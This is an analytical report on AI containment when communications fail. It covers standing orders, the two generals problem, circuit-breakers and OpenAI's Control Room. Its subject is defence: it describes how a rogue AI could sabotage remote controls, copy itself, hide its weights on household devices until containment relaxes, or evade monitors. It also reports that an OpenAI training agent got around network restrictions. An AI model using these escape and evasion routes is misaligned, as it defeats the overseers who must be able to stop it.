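GridEx is the main rehearsal for such an emergency. Grid operators and government agencies have held it every two years since 2011, and thousands of people practise responding to combined physical and cyber attacks, according to Electricity Forum's *After alert on Russian hacking, a renewed focus*. The latest was in November 2025. Participating companies adapt a common scenario to their own area, while senior executives and officials discuss national decisions separately.

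Exercises like NERC's are useful for finding a wrong phone number or two departments that expect each other to make the same call, but they are poor evidence of how often procedures would work. The players know the date in advance, and the real grid keeps running. NERC's public reports mostly collect participants' own lessons and recommendations, and don't count how many instructions arrived or how many people misunderstood them. Real attacks have been much smaller than the simulated ones, but their results are easier to observe.

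### Polish wind and solar farms, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, hackers attacked more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heating plant serving almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, described the attack in a report the following month. At the farms, the hackers damaged the equipment that connected each site to the company running the local grid. The company could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, but they kept generating electricity. At the heating plant, security software blocked a program designed to destroy files.

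The farms had in effect been forced into isolation, and they kept generating. That supports CISA's view that essential equipment can run without its outside links, at least for a while. But CERT Polska judged that the grid would have stayed stable even if all the farms had stopped generating.

The attack is less encouraging for plans that depend on remote shutdown. If the grid company had needed to shut the farms down that day, it could not have sent the command over the damaged links, so somebody would have had to phone or drive to each site. An AI with similar access could damage the remote controls of a data centre's power supply before people tried to use them.

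### American water systems, July 2026

On 26 and 27 July 2026, a coordinated attack hit the control systems of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. The Hacker News (2026) compared the public accounts from four of the towns:

| Town | What failed | What happened to the service |
|---|---|---|
| Braham | The water plant went offline | The city asked residents to use as little water as possible |
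| Plymouth | Mobile data links to two water towers and several sewage pumping stations | Staff ran the system by hand |
| South St. Paul | Automated controls | Services continued |
| Maple Plain | Automated controls | Services continued, and the city declared a local emergency |

The City of Maple Plain (2026) credited its existing contingency procedures, which staff put into effect at once, with maintaining normal operations. According to *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026), Braham's water tower kept the town supplied. Stored water gives people time to act without any need for communication. A town that uses 600,000 litres a day and has 1.2 million litres in its tower can manage for two days, or four if residents halve their use, but it still has to reach residents to ask them to use less.

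The damage extended beyond Minnesota. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that CISA counted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems that attackers targeted in July, most commonly through controllers connected directly to a cellular modem. At least seven states had reported interrupted operations by the end of the month, and SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA* mentions earlier reports of attacks in 12 states.

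Some systems coped less well than Maple Plain's. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) lists lost pressure and flooding among the effects, and warns that low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. CISA reported that attackers changed passwords to lock operators out, and that some communities had to boil their water or run their systems by hand for a sustained period.

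The official accounts are reasonable evidence that manual operation can keep water flowing. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* found that most of the affected utilities kept operating manually. The accounts are weak evidence about a long emergency, because staff who can cover for a failed controller for a few days may not be able to do so for the months that CISA has in mind. Utilities also had an incentive to reassure their customers, and those that coped well may have been more willing to describe what they did.

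The attacks didn't test backup communications between people either. The mobile links that failed in Plymouth connected machines, and none of the four towns reported that its staff had lost phone service. A crew that found a tank nearly empty could presumably ring the control room, but that might not be possible in an AI emergency.

The attackers may have been easier to deal with than a capable AI would be. Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that they followed a pattern of targeting small utilities with exposed controllers and default passwords. But the FBI noticed that several victims had similar equipment set up by outside contractors, which could let an attacker repeat one successful method many times. An AI could look for utilities with such similar setups, and several towns might then call the same contractor for help on the same morning.

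## Acting when nobody can be reached

An operator who can't reach anyone can still follow a standing order, which is an instruction agreed in advance to be carried out under stated conditions. For example, a standing order might require a data-centre manager to switch off the AI servers if every line to the coordinator has failed and there are signs of an intruder. The hard part is choosing conditions that would hold in a real emergency but almost never at other times.

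### The two generals problem

If messages can get lost, two sites can never be certain that they will act together. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem, or the coordinated attack problem. Two generals are camped on separate hills above an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy might capture any messenger they send.

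*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) credits the problem to Jim Gray, who described it in his 1978 notes on database operating systems. In 1975, Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber had published a version about two groups of gangsters.

Suppose General A sends the message "attack at dawn". She won't attack until she knows it arrived, so General B sends a confirmation. But B doesn't know whether his confirmation arrived, and he knows that A won't attack without it, so he waits for her to confirm the confirmation. Halpern and Moses prove that no number of messages is enough:

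1. If no message arrives, B doesn't know about the attack, so the generals can't attack together.
2. Suppose that some procedure does guarantee a joint attack, and take the smallest number of delivered messages with which it works.
3. The general who sends the last of these messages can't tell whether it arrives, so that general attacks either way.
4. Under the procedure, neither general ever attacks alone. The other general must therefore attack even if the last message is lost.
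5. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and the procedure works with one fewer. This contradicts step 2, so no such procedure exists.

The proof holds even when every messenger gets through. *Common knowledge revisited* gives a starker version of the result, in which neither general ever attacks if the procedure never lets one attack alone.

Acting alone does less harm in a shutdown than in a battle, because a data centre that shuts down alone loses business but still stops any copies of the AI on its own machines. Responders can therefore settle for a high probability that everyone will act. If the coordinator sends three messages and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of arriving, at least one arrives 99.9 per cent of the time. She can then switch off her own site without waiting for a reply. The real chance would be lower if the messages relied on the same carrier or power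 supply.

The generals could also agree on a plan before they separate. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* points out that the problem assumes they have no initial plans for attack. If they had agreed a week earlier to attack at dawn on Thursday, they wouldn't need a messenger. Halpern and Moses give the example of licensed drivers, who all know what a red traffic light means and know that the others know it too. Sites that had all signed the same standing order would have a similar advantage.

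Cancelling a prearranged plan still depends on communication. If two sites have orders to switch off at 06:00 unless the coordinator cancels, she can't be certain that both will hear the cancellation. Planners should therefore choose an action that does tolerable harm if one site carries it out by mistake.

### Circuit-breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher's framework, published in May 2026, has two types of response for each of its three classes of containment. Circuit-breakers work automatically and reset quickly, and are for accidents, such as AI systems interacting too fast for people to intervene. Escalation is for an AI that resists. Officials authorise each step and keep it in place until they verify that the threat is gone.

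| Class | Circuit-breakers | Escalation |
|---|---|---|
| 0: up to one facility | Automatic kill switches, limits on how fast systems can act | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems |
| 1: groups of data centres and networks | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up a national network | Network shutdowns, cutting off the AI's computing power |
| 2: power and other critical infrastructure | Shutdowns across several countries at once | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic damage |

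Gruetzemacher argues that developers and governments could install circuit-breakers now with fairly little political difficulty. He also wants them to fail safe, so that a compromised circuit-breaker disconnects the system.

He generally opposes automatic triggers for Class 2 because a false alarm would do so much harm. But he adds in a note that if nobody can reach the people who control the infrastructure, there may need to be protocols for defaulting to a shutdown without further instructions. The suggestion is tentative, and he doesn't specify how long people should keep trying or what other evidence they would need. It is also hard to reconcile with his requirement that the highest political level approve such a shutdown, since people who can't reach a power company may not be able to reach a president either.

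The idea is easier to defend for a single data centre. A manager who wrongly switches off some AI servers can switch them on again, whereas a mistaken regional power cut could kill people before anyone corrected it.

Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he hasn't worked out how responders would tell an accident from an AI that was resisting them. A circuit-breaker that resets itself would be the wrong tool if they misjudged which they were facing.

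### Reactors, stock markets and submarines

Nuclear reactors and stock markets already have automatic shutdowns, and Gruetzemacher uses both as models. In many reactors, electromagnets hold control rods above the core. If instruments detect unsafe conditions, or the magnets lose power, the rods drop and stop the chain reaction without anyone having to make a phone call.

The comparison fails because engineers can measure a reactor's temperature and pressure and know the safe limits, but they have no such gauge for a spreading AI, which might also hide. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. Half of the attacks went undetected in all ten runs, and only eight were caught every time, according to Axios.

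A reactor still needs cooling after it stops. At Fukushima in 2011, the reactors shut down automatically after an earthquake, but a tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling and three cores melted. A standing order to shut down an AI should similarly account for what is needed afterward, by listing the equipment that has to stay on.

American stock exchanges normally halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent. At 20 per cent they close for the day. These halts work because every exchange can see the same index and a pause gives frightened traders time to think. But an AI could use the 15 minutes to find another route, and restarting on a timer would be dangerous if any copies remained.

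Britain's letters of last resort are closer to a standing order. Each new prime minister writes to the commanders of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters stay sealed in a safe on board, and officials destroy them unread when the prime minister leaves office. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, one of the checks a commander makes before opening the letter is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting.

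A commander can therefore follow a human decision without contacting anyone, and doesn't rely on the silence of a single military channel. But a nuclear attack would leave far clearer evidence than the early spread of an AI, which might look like a router fault. The letters can also stay secret because each submarine can act alone. Data centres, power companies and phone companies would need to know each other's rules, or one might cut off a service that another needed to finish shutting down.

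### What AI developers have announced

OpenAI has described its shutdown arrangements in some detail. Guidelight AI Standards compared five AI companies' published containment plans and gave OpenAI the highest score, three out of five, according to ZURB's summary of a TechCrunch report. Some of OpenAI's announcements are goals, and others describe systems that it says are already working.

| Date | Announcement | Status |
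|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Kill switches built into AI hardware | Goal |
| August 2026 | Staff must pause flagged activity unless they can rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes | In use |
| September 2026 | "Fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" | Goal |
| November 2026 | Control Room, which stops a research job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction | In use |

TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* reports that the hardware goal came from Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, who warned that safety software assumes people can pull the plug. The 30-minute rule described earlier, from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), is a kind of standing order because staff already know what to do if they are still unsure.

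On 2 September, OpenAI told two members of Congress that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems*). That work was still far from finished on 20 September, when an agent in training got around network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this after about 15 minutes and a human reviewer started work three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours (Mediafax, *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*).

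NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports OpenAI's explanation that the run "did not stop automatically as expected" and that this caused confusion about whether anyone should stop it. The reviewer had the alert within minutes, so communication had worked. The failure suggests that an automatic system needs a written rule for when people should take over.

Control Room, announced in November, works in the following way, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026):

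1. Each research job registers and receives an identification number.
2. Whenever the job asks a model for output, the software that runs the model checks the number with Control Room.
3. If a person or a monitoring system has stopped the job, Control Room refuses permission and the model produces nothing more.

The job's own code can keep running, so the shutdown doesn't depend on the job obeying an order. There is a delay of up to 35 seconds because the system briefly stores permissions to handle the volume of requests.

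If Control Room itself fails, all requests stop until it recovers, which is the default Gruetzemacher recommends. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this already applied to research on the most advanced models and that OpenAI would extend it to the rest within days.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results for Control Room, and no figures on how often it has used the system or how many false alerts led to a stop. Control Room also works only on software that requests its permission. A copy of a model on a hijacked server could run on software that doesn't send those requests, so Control Room might prevent a spread but couldn't end one already under way.

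Chips that needed regular authorisation could stop a copy wherever it was running. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed such chips in 2024, according to Axios. Versions of the technology exist but would need to be made harder to get around. Barnett and colleagues give hardware-based controls their lowest readiness rating.

### Counting false alarms

The main objection to standing orders is that communications usually fail for harmless reasons. Suppose that 1,000 sites each lose contact harmlessly once a year, and that a real emergency comes once a century. If every site shut down whenever it lost contact, the number of false shutdowns for each emergency would be:

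1,000 sites × 1 a year × 100 years = 100,000

Even if the real emergency cut off all 1,000 sites, only about 1 per cent of the shutdowns would be justified.

A site can reduce false alarms by waiting until several separate channels have failed. Suppose each channel fails independently once a year for about nine hours, or a thousandth of the year. Two channels are both down only if one fails while the other is already out, which happens about 2 × 0.001 = 0.002 times a year at each site, or 200 times in a century across 1,000 sites. With three channels, the rate falls to about 3 × 0.001² times a year at each site, or 0.3 times in a century across all the sites.

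Real channels are rarely so independent. If one outage in 100 takes out every channel at a site, perhaps because of a storm, these shared outages alone cause about 1,000 false alarms. The site could therefore also require a local sign of intrusion, such as an unknown administrator account. The last row assumes such a sign is present by chance in one outage in 100.

| Rule for shutting down | False shutdowns per century, independent outages | False shutdowns per century, one outage in 100 shared |
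|---|---|---|
| One channel silent | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Two channels silent | 200 | 1,200 |
| Three channels silent | 0.3 | 1,000 |
| Three channels silent and a sign of intrusion | 0.003 | 10 |

When sites share outages, the third channel makes little difference, but requiring the sign of intrusion cuts false shutdowns from about 1,000 to ten, or one a decade across all 1,000 sites. A single storm could still cause several of them on the same day.

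The true figure could be higher because outages and signs of intrusion can have the same cause. Security software may raise an alarm only because it has lost contact with its own servers. Human attackers can also cause both, as they did when they cut data links and locked operators out of American water systems in July 2026. Disconnecting from outside networks would be a sensible response to such an attack even if no AI were involved.

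A stricter rule also misses more real emergencies. If only half the sites noticed an intruder, the other half would stay on, and an AI could keep a site running by leaving one line open. A six-hour wait would outlast many harmless outages, but at the upper-limit growth rate from Palisade's simulation, it would also give the AI time to make about 114 copies for each original.

Matching the action to the evidence can ease this trade-off. The order below is an invented example for the company with two data centres described earlier.

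| What the duty manager sees | What the manager does without new orders |
|---|---|
| One channel silent | Tries the others |
| All four channels silent for an hour | Starts no new AI jobs and sends a driver to the other site |
| All four silent and a listed sign of intrusion | Disconnects the AI servers from outside networks |
| The same, and unauthorised programs are still running | Switches off the AI servers but leaves on the cooling, door locks and radios |

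The manager can take the early steps on weaker evidence because they do little harm if the alarm is false. Similarly, a technician needs less certainty to obey a doubtful order when a mistake would do little harm. Gruetzemacher suggests a similar principle for countries, in which officials use a measure only when the damage from the AI is roughly as great as the damage the measure would cause.

### Who could misuse a standing order

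An attacker who knew the rule could cut a site's communication lines and plant a sign of intrusion to make the staff shut the site down. An AI might do this to a company that was hunting it. Keeping the triggers secret would make this harder, but then neighbouring companies couldn't plan around them. One compromise is to share the actions and their order with partners while keeping the exact signs of intrusion confidential.

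Gruetzemacher sees an advantage in publicity, since expecting a strong response might deter an AI from trying to take control. Nobody has tested this, and an AI could instead spread more quietly.

Governments could misuse shutdown powers too. Egypt's government cut off the internet in 2011 on a day of planned protests, and an official could claim that an AI emergency justified doing the same. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that measures for halting dangerous AI would significantly expand governments' authority, but argue that limited oversight now could avoid much more intrusive measures later. A standing order would be harder to abuse if it covered only named AI servers, expired every year and required a public review of each use.

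### Legal authority

A company can usually switch off its own equipment without an official order, but a hosting company that cuts off a paying customer might break its contract. It could avoid much of this risk by writing the conditions of the standing order into the contract. ZURB reports that a lawyer told TechCrunch an AI company could also face a deceptive-marketing claim if it publishes a very specific shutdown promise and fails to keep it.

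New government powers mostly depend on an official being able to send an order. The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed in the United States in July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down the most advanced models (Sweezy, 2026, *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*). Developers would also have to keep the technical ability to suspend their models (Digital Trends, *OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’ after an AI escaped*). The bill was pending in the House of Representatives in September.

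*OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the European Union has been able to order the withdrawal of a model from its market since August 2026. A company could obey such an order without stopping copies already running on hijacked machines. Nor would this power help a power-company engineer who had received no order. To protect that engineer, a law would have to approve certain actions in advance and specify the conditions, the time limit and who pays for a reasonable mistake.

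### Ending the shutdown

A standing order also needs a rule for ending the shutdown that works without communications. If every site restarts after 24 hours, the AI only has to wait out the shutdown. But if sites need permission to restart and the coordinator has no way to send it, they all stay off indefinitely.

Gruetzemacher describes how a contained AI might survive by hiding pieces of its weights on many household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When news reports suggest that people are relaxing containment, the program reassembles the AI. A week without signs of the AI after the shutdown would therefore be poor evidence that it was gone.

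He recommends restarting computers in a "safe mode" with limited functions while engineers check them, and wants AI data centres to consider a version designed for this purpose. For power stations, he suggests requiring two people to authenticate themselves in person before a restart. The surest method is to replace the affected networks and computers, but he thinks this is unlikely unless the damage was close to existential.

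A site could restart in stages. Radios and phones should stay on throughout or come back first, so that responders can compare what they have found. Ordinary computers could follow after inspection, still disconnected from the internet. AI servers would come last, and only after the site received, by courier if necessary, a signed release approved by two people. The coordinator could never be certain that every site had received the release, but a site that missed it would keep its AI servers off until someone arrived.
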